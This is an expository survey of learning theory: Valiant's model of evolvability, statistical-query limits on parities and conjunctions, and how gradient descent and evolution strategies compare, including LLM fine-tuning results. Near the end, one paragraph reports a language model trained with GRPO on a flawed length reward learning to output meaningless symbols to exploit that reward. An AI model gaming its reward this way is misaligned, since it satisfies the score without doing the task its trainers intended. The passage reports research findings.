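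A learner that doesn't know how often x₂ is off can't always answer the earlier question about conjunctions, which was how often x₂ is off when the right answer is yes. By the formula, the answer is half the frequency with which x₂ is off, plus half the correlation between f and a function that is 1 when x₂ is off and 0 when it is on. Suppose that correlation is −1/4. If x₂ is off half the time, the answer is 1/8, and x₂ isn't part of the rule. If x₂ is off a quarter of the time, the answer is 0, and x₂ may well be part of the rule. The correlation is the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell from this query whether to keep x₂.

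If the distribution is fixed, the missing frequencies can be built into the mutation scheme. In *The Learning Power of Evolution*, Feldman and Valiant (2008) conclude that every class known to be SQ-learnable is then evolvable. But the scheme must already suit the environment, so the result no longer holds if the frequencies change, as they do when a species moves or the climate shifts.

### Rules that cannot evolve under every distribution

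A linear separator gives each variable a weight, adds up the weights of the variables that are on, and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. A decision list is a series of tests such as "if x₃ is on, answer yes; otherwise, if x₇ is on, answer no", and so on. Every decision list is a linear separator, although the weights may have to be exponentially large so that each test can outweigh all the later ones.

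In 2008 Feldman proved that neither class is even weakly evolvable across all distributions. A class is weakly evolvable if evolution can reliably reach a performance of at least one over a polynomial, which is slightly better than coin-tossing. Both classes are less exotic than long parities. Linear separators are among the oldest tools in machine learning, and statistical-query algorithms can learn them under every distribution. Evolution in Valiant's model can't, because it lacks the information about frequencies.

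Conjunctions are weakly evolvable under every distribution, because either a constant answer or one of the conjunction's own variables always correlates noticeably with the target. Feldman and Valiant asked in 2008 whether evolution could improve from this weak performance to high performance. Feldman answered no in 2011, with a proof that makes conjunctions look like parity functions.

Under the uniform distribution, a conjunction correlates with the parity function of every subset of its variables, including the single variables that guided evolution in Valiant's theorem on conjunctions. For each conjunction of k variables, Feldman constructs a distribution that removes the conjunction's correlations with parities of k/3 variables or fewer, so it can be detected only through its correlations with longer parities. This changes the environment only moderately, as no condition becomes more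 than three times as frequent as before or less than a third as frequent.

He then picks a set of at least (n/8k)^(k/3) conjunctions, no two of which share more than k/3 variables, so no long parity can correlate with more than one of them. One test can detect at most 16/τ² of these conjunctions. If k grows with n, however slowly, the size of the set grows faster than any polynomial in n.

The theorem applies only to some conjunctions and some levels of error. Two-variable conjunctions can evolve under every distribution, because a mutation scheme can propose every pair. For conjunctions of k variables, the bound on the number of tests applies only when the permitted error is at most 2⁻ᵏ/6, or about one mistake in six billion for k = 30. Feldman's general conclusion covers any error that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it doesn't exclude a scheme that reaches 99% accuracy under every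 distribution but never exceeds it.

*Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (Yu and Zhou, 2009) claimed the opposite. That would make conjunctions evolvable under every distribution, which Feldman's theorem rules out. The preprint's abstract is now a single sentence promising an updated version. The claim is tempting because its counterpart is true for PAC learning and statistical queries, where boosting turns a learner that barely beats chance into an accurate one by running it repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the cases that the current hypothesis gets wrong.

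Boosting needs averages that don't involve the target, which a CSQ learner can't query. Yu and Zhou try to avoid this problem by using the current hypothesis as a stand-in for the target. The proof seems to fail at this step because boosting puts most of its weight on the cases where the current hypothesis is wrong, and is therefore a bad stand-in. The resulting error can be larger than the quantity the learner is estimating. Feldman concluded more generally that traditional boosting methods can't be adapted to evolution. A population that can always evolve to do a little better than chance may therefore have no feasible way to evolve to do well.

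### Limits on computation

The results on parities, linear separators, decision lists and conjunctions are about the information selection supplies, so they would hold even if the mutation procedure could do unlimited computing between generations. Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, asked whether there are also cases where selection supplies enough information but mutation can't do the computing needed to use it.

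He built such a case from Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. Each ideal function in his class agrees with some circuit on most inputs. On a set of reserved inputs, it instead encodes a string of bits that lists enough labelled examples of the circuit to identify it. A polynomial number of correlational queries can recover the string one bit at a time. A mutation procedure with unlimited computing power could then search for a circuit that fits the examples, so the class would evolve with a feasible population size and number of generations.

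A mutation procedure that runs in polynomial time can't do this if, as Kanade assumes, no feasible algorithm can learn polynomial-size circuits from random examples under the uniform distribution, even slightly better than chance. The assumption holds if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them, but nobody has proved that they exist. A PAC learner could write its own labelled examples into the string and then simulate evolution, so an efficient way to evolve Kanade's class would also be an efficient way to learn circuits. The class is artificial, but it shows that evolution can get plentiful feedback from selection and still have no feasible way to reach the target.

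Valiant had already listed four impediments to evolution, of which two depend on unproven assumptions about computing:

| Impediment | Example | Needs an unproven assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism is too complex for the number of experiences available | All monotone functions | No |
| The hypotheses have to take a form in which finding a good one is hard | Threshold rules with weights of 0 or 1 | Yes |
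| The class is so rich that learning it in any form would solve a problem believed to be hard | Circuits of polynomial size | Yes |
| Tests of a feasible number of variants reveal too little about the target | Parity functions | No |

The first three apply to learning in general, and Valiant regards only the last as particular to evolution.

A yes-or-no function is monotone if turning a variable on never changes the answer from yes to no. Suppose a function of 50 variables always answers no when fewer than 25 are on and yes when more than 25 are on. It will be monotone whatever it answers for each of the 126 trillion combinations with exactly 25 on. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, notes that learning monotone functions accurately under uniform inputs takes an exponential number of examples, although doing slightly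 better than chance is feasible.

The limit on threshold rules is the easiest to avoid. These rules count how many variables in some subset are on and compare the count with a threshold. If the hypotheses must be threshold rules too, even a PAC learner can't find good ones efficiently for every distribution, unless NP = RP, which would mean roughly that fast randomised algorithms exist for all problems whose solutions are quick to check. But a PAC learner can find good hypotheses efficiently if they may use arbitrary weights, by using linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities.

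## What changes when the model of evolution is made richer

Valiant's basic model leaves out sexual reproduction and treats every response as either right or wrong, whereas real organisms recombine their genes and can respond by degrees. Adding such features might let more classes of functions evolve, or it might only change how long evolution takes.

### Recombination

Recombination changes only the speed of evolution. Paul Valiant (2014), in *Evolvability of Real Functions*, points out that mutation in the basic model can already simulate recombination if one treats a whole population's genomes as one long genome, as Leslie Valiant suggested. Every class that evolves with recombination therefore also evolves without it, though with a polynomial slowdown.

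The saving in generations can still be exponential. Kanade proved this in another 2011 paper, *Evolution with Recombination*, by starting from parallel CSQ algorithms, which make a batch of correlational queries at once and use all the answers to choose the next batch. A sexual population can imitate such an algorithm in a number of generations that grows with the number of batches, times some logarithmic factors, however many queries each batch contains. Different organisms test different queries in the same generation, and mating then combines the answers. If every mating combined two parents' separate answers, a genome could hold 1,024 answers after ten generations.

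Take a rule that outputs yes when a weighted sum of n inputs is positive. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly in all directions and that the squares of the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The correlation between the ideal function and the sign of input i is then

(2/π) arcsin(wᵢ).

So n queries reveal all the weights, and none of them has to wait for the answer to another.

Without recombination, each generation passes on much less information. Paul Valiant (2012), in *Distribution Free Evolvability of Polynomial Functions over all Convex Loss Functions*, notes that each generation's only feedback is which child survives. With a million variants, that is at most 20 bits. Getting the signs of 1,000 weights right can take 1,000 bits, or 50 generations, and a million weights can take 50,000 generations. Ideal mating would need about 11 generations for 1,000 weights and 21 for a million.

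This reduction in generations requires a larger and more varied population, with at least one genotype for each query in the batch and enough experiences to test them all. The size of the reduction also depends on the concept class. For monotone conjunctions under uniform inputs, Diochnos and Turán's analysis already gives very few generations without recombination.

### Graded responses

Graded feedback does enlarge what can evolve. Suppose a cell can make an intermediate amount of a protein, so that a hypothesis φ can take any value from −1 to +1. A loss function L(y, y′) then gives the penalty for responding with y′ when the best response is y. The linear loss is |y′ − y| and the quadratic loss is (y′ − y)². Feldman, in *Robustness of Evolvability* (2009), rescales the average loss so that performance still runs from −1 to +1:

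Perf(φ) = 1 − 2E[L(f, φ)] / L(−1, 1).

For hypotheses that only answer −1 or +1, this is the same as Valiant's measure whichever loss function one uses. The choice matters for intermediate responses. Under the linear loss, the penalty for a response of 0 is half that for a full mistake, which is also the average penalty for guessing by coin toss. Under the quadratic loss, it is only a quarter of the penalty for a full mistake.

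With the quadratic loss, the formula multiplies out to

Perf(φ) = ½ + E[fφ] − ½E[φ²].

The last term doesn't involve the target. It depends on how often each condition occurs, which is exactly what a CSQ learner can't find out. In the earlier example, the correlation was −1/4 whether x₂ was off half the time or a quarter of the time. Let φ be 1 when x₂ is off and 0 when it is on, and let a second variant respond with −φ:

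| Variant and loss | x₂ off half the time | x₂ off a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| φ, linear loss | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| −φ, linear loss | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| φ, quadratic loss | 0 | 1/8 |
| −φ, quadratic loss | 1/2 | 5/8 |

The two quadratic scores always add up to 1 − E[φ²], so together they reveal how often x₂ is off.

Feldman proved that this works for practically any loss function that isn't quasi-linear. A loss function is quasi-linear if L(1, y) + L(−1, y) is the same for every response y. With such a loss, the evolvable classes are those that correlational queries can learn. With any other loss that meets some mild conditions, the evolvable classes are the SQ-learnable ones. Conjunctions, decision lists and linear separators can then evolve under every distribution, which the basic model rules out. Parity functions still can't, because even unrestricted statistical queries can't learn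 them.

A slight curve in the loss function helps only a little. If the loss is 99% linear and 1% quadratic, the term that carries the frequencies shrinks by a factor of 100, and measuring it takes about 10,000 times as many experiences. Exact linearity would be a coincidence in nature, which makes the larger class look more realistic, but Feldman leaves open whether and when nonlinear feedback is biologically plausible.

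His general proof again relies on a genome that stores the answers to queries. In his 2010 paper, Feldman found a more natural process for the quadratic loss. Let ψ be the current hypothesis, and suppose some function g, with values between −1 and +1, has a correlation of at least γ with the remaining error f − ψ. A mutation that adds γg to ψ then gives

E[(f − ψ − γg)²] ≤ E[(f − ψ)²] − γ².

Clipping any response that now lies outside the range from −1 to +1 can only reduce the error further. The squared error starts at no more than 4, so evolution needs at most 4/γ² such steps, or 400 if γ is 0.1. Performance never has to fall. Every class that is SQ-learnable over a given distribution can evolve this way over that distribution. Conjunctions and disjunctions can do so under every distribution, through mutations that slightly adjust how much each variable contributes.

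### Quantities instead of yes and no

Paul Valiant makes the conditions and the best responses real numbers too. For example, the best concentration of one protein may depend on the concentrations of others. He proved that a single evolution algorithm works for all linear functions, and for polynomials of any fixed degree, under every distribution and every convex loss function, as long as the quantities involved are suitably bounded. With a convex loss, the average loss is a bowl-shaped function of the polynomial's coefficients. Standard optimisation methods can find the minimum of such a function from approximate values, and evolution can imitate these methods.

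He concedes that such an imitation is not a convincing picture of biology, so he also analyses a simpler process. Each parent has many children, each displaced from the parent in a random direction, and selection keeps the better ones. He proves that this process makes steady progress under the quadratic loss, and he conjectures that it works much more widely.

The restriction to a fixed degree matters because the number of coefficients grows rapidly with degree. A polynomial of degree 2 in 50 variables has 1,326 coefficients, while one of degree 25 has about 5 × 10¹⁹. If inputs are +1 or −1, the parity function of 25 variables is, up to sign, their product, which has degree 25. The result therefore doesn't show that long parity functions are evolvable.

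These general constructions may need genomes that encode very complicated circuits. Angelino and Kanade, in *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions*, argue that real circuits are much simpler. In one yeast network, 157 proteins regulated 4,410 genes, but each gene had only about 2.9 regulators on average. They therefore study linear functions that depend on only k of n inputs, and allow only hypotheses that also use few inputs. Under quadratic loss, and with enough random variation in each input, the number of generations these functions need to evolve doesn't depend on n. The number of mutations tried in each generation still grows with n, because selection has to find the relevant inputs among all the others. Paul Valiant's theorem already covers linear functions, so this result's contribution is speed and simplicity.

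### Noise that varies between conditions

Kearns's result on wrong labels assumed that every label has the same chance of being wrong. *Classification Under Misspecification* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) studies Massart noise, in which the chance η(x) of a wrong label may differ between conditions but never exceeds a limit below one half. Massart noise produces no more wrong labels on average than a constant rate at that limit, but algorithms that rely on a constant rate fail under it.

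The link to evolution comes from the average noisy label in condition x, which is (1 − 2η(x))f(x). A hypothesis r therefore has a correlation of

E[(1 − 2η(x)) f(x) r(x)]

with the noisy labels. Up to a constant factor, this is the performance r would have without noise if the noisier conditions were rarer. For an evolving population, then, varying noise amounts to a change in the distribution. An SQ learner can measure how often each condition occurs, but that doesn't tell it the noise rates, so it loses the advantage that it usually has over evolution.

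Chen and colleagues used the connection to extend Feldman's negative result on linear separators to ordinary learning. Under Massart noise, no SQ algorithm that makes a polynomial number of queries can get arbitrarily close to the error of the best linear separator. Conversely, algorithms that tolerate Massart noise under a particular distribution yield new evolution algorithms, which can also handle slow drift.

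### Starting points and population size

In evolvability with initialization, one of Valiant's versions of the model, evolution only has to succeed from one fixed starting hypothesis, the same one for every target. This makes conjunctions much easier to evolve, even with negations. In the worked example, adding a right variable to the empty hypothesis raised the score more than adding a wrong one did. If selection always takes the best variant, a population that starts from the empty hypothesis never picks up a wrong variable.

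Letting evolution begin from a fixed start doesn't enlarge the evolvable class, because a CSQ learner can simulate that kind of evolution too, and every CSQ-learnable class can evolve from any start. But the general construction lets organisms return to the starting state by gradually getting worse until they do no better than random guessing. Feldman thought this defeated the purpose of requiring success from every start, which was to avoid such declines. In 2009 he left open whether every evolvable class can evolve without them.

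In the basic model, a tiny difference in measured performance can decide whether a variant has any chance of surviving. Feldman showed that every CSQ-learnable class still evolves when selection only slightly shifts the odds towards variants that perform noticeably better, but his proof requires a fixed starting point.

Valiant's other way to return evolution to a starting state is to vary the population size. In variable population evolution, the number of experiences per variant can fall so low that a harmful mutation looks neutral or beneficial. Suppose the current hypothesis scores 1/2 and a mutant scores 0. With ten experiences each, the mutant does at least as well about one time in six. With a thousand each, this practically never happens. A small population can therefore return to a poor hypothesis, and a large one can then start improving from there. Valiant notes that the evolution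 algorithm doesn't control population size, so a scheme that needs a particular schedule of sizes depends on the environment to provide it.

### Models without an ideal function

Other computational models of evolution leave out the ideal function and work directly with the fitness of genotypes. Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, assume sexual recombination and weak selection, meaning that genotypes differ only slightly in fitness. They prove that evolution is then equivalent to a repeated game in which the players are genes and each gene's possible moves are its alleles, or variants. All the genes receive the same payoff, the organism's fitness. In each generation, the frequency of an allele changes by the rule

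new frequency = old frequency × (1 + s × average payoff) / normalising factor,

where s is the strength of selection and the average is over the genetic backgrounds in which the allele currently occurs. Computer scientists know this rule as the multiplicative weights update algorithm, and use it for many learning and optimisation problems.

If s is 0.01 and one allele always scores 1 while the other scores 0, the better allele needs about 920 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population. Such slow change preserves variety. The paper addresses two puzzles, how variety is preserved and what role sex plays.

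The equivalence doesn't guarantee that the best combination wins. Suppose alleles A and B together score 0.5, a and b together score 1, and mixed pairs score 0. If A and B each start at a frequency above two thirds, a is usually paired with B and b with A, so a and b die out even though they form the best pair.

Artem Kaznatcheev (2019) proved in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* that selection sometimes can't reach such a local peak quickly. He treats evolution as movement between genotypes that differ by one mutation, and calls a genotype a local peak if no single mutation improves it. On some landscapes with only one peak, a population that keeps moving to fitter neighbours needs exponentially many steps to get there. On some more rugged landscapes, no feasible evolutionary process can find a local peak, provided that a certain family of local search problems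 has no efficient algorithm, as most computer scientists believe.

These results are consistent with Valiant's. If fitness stays within a fixed range, an exponentially long climb must consist mostly of exponentially small gains, which a population in Valiant's model could not detect. If every step must raise performance by at least t, there can be at most 2/t steps in a row, because performance ranges from −1 to +1. Hard landscapes don't stop adaptation, since fitness can keep rising for as long as the peak is out of reach. Kaznatcheev leaves open the empirical question of how common these landscapes are in nature.

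### Valiant's conjecture

Biological evolution may have powers that none of these models include. Valiant conjectured that any such power "also lies within the realm of the PAC learnable". Graded feedback fits the conjecture, because it extends evolution from CSQ to SQ learning, and every SQ-learnable class is PAC-learnable. More generally, a PAC learner can simulate any process that scores genotypes on random experiences and computes the next generation in polynomial time.

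Refuting the conjecture would require a class of functions that is not PAC-learnable and a feasible biological mechanism that evolves every function in it. One remarkable organ would not be enough, since a learner can have any single function built in. The mechanism would have to use information or computation that a PAC learner doesn't have. Organisms that choose or create their conditions might get such information, much like the learner in Valiant's 1984 paper that can query an oracle. Feldman mentions that the model could also allow quantum computation, which might give mutation more computing power than an ordinary PAC learner has. If the functions in the class are quick to compute, proving that it is not PAC-learnable generally requires an unproven assumption.

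## What gradient descent can learn, compared with evolution

Gradient descent, like natural selection, learns about the target through averages over many examples. Whether it shares evolution's limits depends mainly on how many examples go into each average, how precisely the computer records the result, and which weights the network starts with.

### Slopes as statistical queries

Let f_w(x) be the output of a network with weights w, and let the error on an example be ½(f_w(x) − y)², where y is the correct label. The slope of the average error with respect to one weight is then

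E[f_w(x) s(x)] − E[y s(x)],

where s(x) is the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. The second term is a correlation with the target, which is what a correlational query measures. The first term doesn't involve the target, but it depends on how often each input occurs. A slope is therefore the answer to a full statistical query, and gradient descent gets one for every weight at every step.

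The argument that ruled out the evolution of parity functions also applies to gradient descent. With 50 variables and s(x) between −1 and +1, training on nearly any parity function gives the network almost the same gradient as training on labels chosen by coin toss.

Abbe and Sandon turned this observation into a theorem about gradient descent with noise. They describe a class of functions by its cross-predictability, CP, which is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the class. For all parity functions on n variables, CP is 2⁻ⁿ. If each step averages over m fresh examples and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the weights, the trained network's accuracy is at most

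1/2 + (J/σ) × (1/m + CP)^(1/4).

Here J is the total distance that the gradients would move the weights if the labels were random. J stays polynomial as long as the network size, number of steps and step size do. So when m is very large and CP is tiny, the network can't do noticeably better than guessing, whatever its design and starting weights.

For parity functions, they prove a sharper result. If the noise has a variance of at least 2^(−n/10), training on the full gradient fails with fewer than 2^(n/10) steps. The theorem holds for large enough n, and at n = 1,000, 2^(n/10) is about 10³⁰. Even noise this small is enough to hide the little signal left after averaging, though Gaussian elimination could remove noise of the same size from its labels by rounding.

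Full gradient descent can learn short parities, as evolution can. Under polynomial limits, it can learn a random parity function of k variables out of n if and only if k stays fixed as n grows.

### Learning from one example at a time

The bound excludes nothing when m = 1, where SGD uses one example per step. Abbe and Sandon proved that if some algorithm learns a class of functions in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples, then there is a network of polynomial size that this form of SGD can train to practically the same accuracy. The network's starting weights don't depend on which function is the target, and a computer can work them out in polynomial time. The result still holds when there are small errors in every weight update.

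SGD can learn parity functions, which neither evolution nor any statistical query algorithm can learn. Each example gives a linear equation, and a suitable network trained on one example at a time can collect these equations and solve them by Gaussian elimination. Averaging over all examples would mix the equations together.

### Batch size and precision

Engineers usually train with batch sizes between these extremes. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) worked out what SGD can learn with b examples per batch when the computer rounds each slope to a multiple of ρ. Slopes lie between −1 and +1, and a smaller ρ means finer precision.

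- If b is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitable network can learn whatever a PAC learner can.
- If b is well above log(n)/ρ², SGD with a polynomial number of weights and steps can learn only what statistical queries can.
- For batch sizes in between, the paper leaves the question open.

If ρ is 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001) and n is 1,000, the first condition requires fewer than 128 examples per batch, while log(n)/ρ² is about 7 million.

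The second number is only a guide to how the threshold grows. The theorem requires bρ² > C log(Tp/δ). Here T is the number of steps, p is the number of weights, δ is the error that the comparison may add, and C is a constant with no stated value. With a million steps, a billion weights and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 39, so b would have to exceed 41 million times C. Real hardware also rounds numbers in proportion to their size, so ρ has no exact counterpart there.

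The two thresholds arise because a batch can affect the recorded slope through single examples and through random variation in the sample as a whole. Suppose the slope is the fraction of examples with some property. In a batch of 100, one example changes this fraction by 0.01, about ten rounding units, so the exact count can be recovered from the slope. In a batch of 100,000, rounding hides any single example, but random variation in the sample can still move the fraction by more than a rounding unit. In a batch of 100 million, rounding hides that variation too, and the network gets only the information a statistical query would provide.

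Gradient descent does not need randomly drawn batches to match PAC learners. Abbe and colleagues also proved that gradient descent on one fixed set of m examples can match any PAC learner that uses m examples, if ρ is below 1/(8m). The failure of full gradients on parities therefore depends on noise or rounding.

### How the simulation works

These proofs build a network that carries out some other learning algorithm. The basic component is a weight that stores the answer to a question about the data, such as what fraction of a batch has label 0 and x₂ off. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and the output is 1 − wφ(x), where φ(x) is 1 if x₂ is off and 0 if it is on. The weight w starts at 0, so the output is 1 for every input, and only examples labelled 0 produce an error. The slope of the loss with respect to w is then minus that fraction. One step of size 1 makes w equal to the fraction, and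 the rest of the network can use it to determine the next question.

A network can recover whole examples from such averages if the precision is fine enough to give exact counts:

1. It counts how many examples in a batch have a 1 in the first position, and picks 1 or 0 at random in proportion to the counts.
2. It takes a new batch and does the same for the second position, among only the examples that begin with the chosen value.
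3. It continues with longer and longer beginnings until exactly one example in a batch matches, and then reads off the rest of that example.

The results have the same distribution as real examples, so the network can pass them to any PAC learner built into it. To learn a parity function of 50 variables, it could collect 60 examples and run Gaussian elimination on them. If the simulation can add up to 0.01 to the error, the proof allows about 6 million training steps for collecting the examples.

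The learning algorithm is already in the starting weights, and gradient descent only brings in data and writes to memory. Feldman's proof that every CSQ-learnable class can evolve uses the same method, with a genome in place of the network. Both proofs show that a process can in principle learn a class, but not that it is likely to do so without a designer who already had the algorithm.

Abbe and colleagues make this point about their own theorem. They don't think modern deep learning behaves like their constructions, which need "an extremely particular initialization". They suggest looking for restrictions on networks and starting weights that would rule out such constructions but still allow what works in practice. Even a mild restriction can matter, and they cite a 2021 result by Malach and colleagues that gradient descent can lose much of its power if the network's output must start close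 to zero.

### Parity functions in ordinary networks

An ordinary network starts with random weights, which contain no ready-made learning algorithm. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried to train such networks to learn parity functions and failed. They also proved, as Abbe and Sandon recount, that the gradient is almost the same whichever parity function is the target.

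Barak and colleagues reported more success in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), where SGD learned parities of a few variables "near the computational limit". The two findings are compatible because the limit depends on the size of the hidden subset. Fifty variables have 19,600 subsets of size 3 but about 126 trillion of size 25. A method can therefore be close to the best that statistical queries allow and still fail on the larger subsets.

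Abbe and Sandon's symmetry argument about random starting weights compares a hidden subset of the variables with other subsets of the same size. It doesn't cover the parity function of all n variables, because the full set is the only subset of its size. More recent work closes this gap.

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that gradient descent also fails to learn fixed parity functions. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution, and training adds slight noise to gradient descent. For any fixed parity function, the number of steps needed to reduce the error by more than a tiny amount is exponential in the number of input bits the function depends on, even though the network is large enough to represent the function.

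The theorem depends on these standard assumptions. Abbe and Boix-Adsera had shown in 2022 that gradient descent can make some progress on parities if the units have a bump-shaped response curve and the starting weights are whole numbers. All these experiments and theorems are also limited to training on the final answer alone.

### What one step costs

Backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, finds the slopes for all the weights with one forward and one backward pass through the network for each example. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much computing as the forward pass. A population that tested one weight at a time would need a separate variant for each weight, so a network with 7 billion weights would need 7 billion variants. When Abbe and colleagues simulate SGD with statistical queries, they likewise count each step as p queries, one for every weight.

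The two processes also differ in how much each step can record. Choosing a single survivor passes on only a few bits, whereas a gradient step can change every weight. Some functions require such broad updates. Abbe and Sandon proved that SGD can't learn parities on n-bit inputs in a polynomial number of steps if it stores each weight to limited precision and changes so few weights per step that it records far fewer than n bits about each example.

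A mutation can also change every weight at once, but in a random direction. Selection can still approximate a gradient step by combining the results of many such mutations.

### When selection approximates a gradient step

Evolution strategies are a family of engineering methods based on this idea. In the version that researchers now use for language models, the parent is a network with d weights θ, and each step goes as follows:

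1. Draw N random mutations ε₁ to ε_N. Each contains d independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Score the N variants with weights θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the mutations.
3. Turn each score into a z-score Zᵢ, by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation.
4. Add (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ to the parent's weights, where α sets the size of the step.

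Suppose the reward is roughly linear over the size of a mutation, with gradient g. Variant i then scores about σ(g·εᵢ) more than the parent, and its z-score is about (g·εᵢ)/|g|, the component of εᵢ along the gradient. The average of Zᵢεᵢ over all possible mutations is g/|g|, so the expected update is a step of length α along the gradient. Averaging cancels the changes unrelated to the score and keeps those that raise it, even though you can't tell from any single score which weights helped.

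Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, proved that as the number of parameters d grows, the expected update converges to the gradient if the mutation scale σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, provided that the reward is smooth near the parent and doesn't grow too fast elsewhere. A mutation's length is about σ√d, so under this condition it shrinks towards zero. If σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the update can keep a contribution from the reward's third derivatives. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit, even for some smooth rewards.

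With a finite population, the random parts of the mutations don't cancel completely. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate that each step moves the weights about √(d/N) times as far in irrelevant directions as in useful ones, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of variants. For 7 billion weights and 30 variants, that ratio is about 15,000.

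Keeping a single survivor, as Valiant's model does, is less efficient than combining all the mutations, as evolution strategies do. On a linear landscape, the best of 30 random mutations moves about 2 units in the direction of the gradient, while the combined update, scaled to the same total length, moves about √30, or 5.5, units. Because they combine mutations, evolution strategies are closer to the model of Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, in which every allele becomes more or less common according to its average payoff.

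Dailey and colleagues saw the difference when they trained a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles and arithmetic problems. Partway through training, nearly all 30 variants in each generation scored worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. Under Valiant's rule, if the drops in score exceeded the tolerance, selection would reject all the variants and the population would not change.

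Their explanation is that the reward curves downwards around a well-trained parent. Random mutations in so many dimensions have nearly the same length, so the curvature lowers their rewards by about the same amount. The z-scores remove this shared loss, and the remaining differences still show which directions are better. Smaller mutations did produce some variants that beat the parent, but training was slower because fine irregularities in the reward obscured the differences between variants. Moving towards the best of the 30 variants also worked less well than combining them all.

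In Dailey and colleagues' mathematical model, the useful part of each update points along the gradient, although they describe this method as a new paradigm of optimisation, distinct from gradient descent. Like natural selection, evolution strategies receive only total scores for whole variants as feedback, but they use those scores to estimate the kind of step that gradient descent computes directly.

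### Evolution strategies for large language models

Until recently, researchers had applied these methods to all of a network's weights only in networks with at most a few million weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used them, with populations of just 30, to fine-tune pretrained language models (train them further on a particular task) with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers into a target value with basic arithmetic. The paper compared the methods with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that use gradients.

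| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO (better of two settings) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

In most cases, evolution strategies matched the accuracy of the gradient methods with less than a fifth as many evaluations of training problems. This evidence is limited to a single task, though, and a later comparison found a smaller advantage. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-weight model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 300 steps, evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. After 100 steps, they were slightly ahead on three tasks and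 well behind on chemistry.

Sarkar and colleagues made large populations practical by giving the mutations a simple structure that graphics processors handle efficiently. They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics problems for 12 hours on 32 processors. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME.

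The success of such small populations indicates that a pretrained network can change a great deal in most directions without losing its ability at a task. Hoy and colleagues modelled the movement irrelevant to the task as a random walk, which after T steps should take the weights a distance of about α√(Td/N). For their first task, the predicted distance was 87 and the measured distance was 87.28. GRPO reached similar accuracy but moved the weights a distance of only 1.00. The two changes were almost at right angles, yet accuracy did not collapse anywhere on the straight line between the two trained networks.

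Training may weaken a model's other abilities. Training on the four tasks in turn lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies, but raised it to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), report a steady loss of earlier skills with evolution strategies, which they attribute to weight changes about 1,000 times as large as GRPO's. Ba, Zheng and colleagues, in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), object that this result comes from one model, one training task and one other test, with little training data, so the cause might be overfitting to the training set.

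Gradient descent and evolution strategies can also respond differently to the same flawed reward. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-weight model only for giving answers about as long as the shortest correct one. When trained with GRPO, a gradient-based method, the model sometimes learned to output a few meaningless symbols, unless a large enough penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. With evolution strategies, it never did this in their runs, even without a penalty. They suggest that evolution strategies favour weights that still score well after small changes, which often stop an exploit from working. If so, selection and gradient descent have different inductive biases even when they use the same reward. However, results from one model on one task are weak evidence for a general difference.

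All these models had already learned language through gradient descent. Sarkar and colleagues also pretrained a small language model from random weights without gradients. With a population of 1,048,576, it predicted text somewhat better than a model of similar dimensions that SGD had trained on batches of the same size (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better). However, the two models had different designs, and training the evolved one took about 180 times as many processor-hours. A population of two did much worse, so the tiny populations that suffice for fine-tuning don't indicate how much compute pretraining from random weights would need.

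### Ordering the four kinds of learning

If each process may use the best mutation scheme or network that anyone could design, and only polynomial resources, the order from weakest to strongest is

evolution ≤ SQ learning ≤ SGD ≤ PAC learning,

where "≤" means that the process on the right can learn every class that the one on the left can. Whether two neighbours are equal depends on further conditions.

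| Relation | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Evolution is weaker than SQ learning | Feedback as in Valiant's basic model, and one scheme must work for every distribution of inputs |
| Evolution equals SQ learning | Graded feedback with a loss that isn't quasi-linear; or basic feedback with a distribution fixed in advance, for every class known to be SQ-learnable |
| SGD can do at least as much as SQ learning | Any batch size, with a purpose-built network and precision somewhat finer than the queries' tolerance |
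| SGD equals SQ learning | Batch size well above log(n)/ρ² |
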